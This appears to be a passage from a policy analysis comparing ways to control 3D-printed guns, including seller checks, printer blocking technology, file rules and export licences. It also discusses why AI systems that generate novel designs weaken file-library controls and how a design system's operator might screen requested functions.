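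The allegation concerns how the company marketed its filament, and California's rules on printers also look at marketing. If a seller advertises printers to people who want to make guns and doesn't verify that the buyer may legally make them, a court can presume that the seller knowingly or recklessly helped to break the law. These rules discourage companies from seeking out dangerous customers, but they give an ordinary filament company no reason to examine its orders.

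### Comparing the new controls with suppliers

A supplier check applies to people who already own a printer, as long as they still have to buy something. The seller also doesn't need a list of forbidden objects to notice that a customer's story makes no sense. The new controls have only some of these advantages.

| Control | Does a person see the purpose? | Does it cover machines already sold? | Does it work for an object nobody has listed? |
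|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's questions about an order | Sometimes | Yes, if the owner still has to buy something | Yes, if the seller notices a problem |
| Blocking technology in printers | No | No, unless the owner sells the printer | Possibly for a new gun; not for other objects |
| Rules on files | Usually only after a complaint or an investigation | Yes | Possibly for a new gun; not for other objects |
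| Export licence for a metal printer | Yes, once | No, except when it moves to another country | Yes for the sale, but not for later prints |
| Export licence for powder | Yes, with each application | Yes, while the owner needs imported powder | Yes, if the official notices a problem |

Blocking technology would spread slowly. TechRadar points out that Californians who already own printers won't have to change them. If owners replaced a fifth of their printers every year, about a third of the machines in use when the ban began would still be running five years later. Both state laws could apply to sales of used printers because neither exempts them, though California's June version exempted some.

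The last column matters most for AI systems that design new objects. A library of known files is useful against guns because many people download the same few designs. If an AI system can produce a different design for each user, the library may never contain the one being printed. Shape analysis might still recognise a new gun, because the way a gun works limits its shape. But both state laws cover only firearms and related parts, so a printer that complied with either law could still make an unfamiliar device that was dangerous for another reason.

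Lawmakers could add more categories, but they would have to describe each one well enough for software to recognise it. Many objects are also dangerous only when certain people have them. *From Ukraine’s War Effort to U.S. Restrictions* describes volunteers in more than 20 countries who print trench periscopes and drone parts for Ukraine, and software examining one of those parts could not determine which army would receive it.

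The operator of a design system could check for danger before there is a shape to examine. Drexler's design modules receive a physical description that includes what the object must do, which a print file usually omits. A reviewer could compare this description with a list of dangerous functions instead of having to recognise a shape that nobody had drawn before. Somebody would still have to write the list, and many functions are ambiguous. A request for a small high-pressure gas container might come from a diver, a laboratory or a person planning an attack, so the reviewer would have to ask the customer what it was for.
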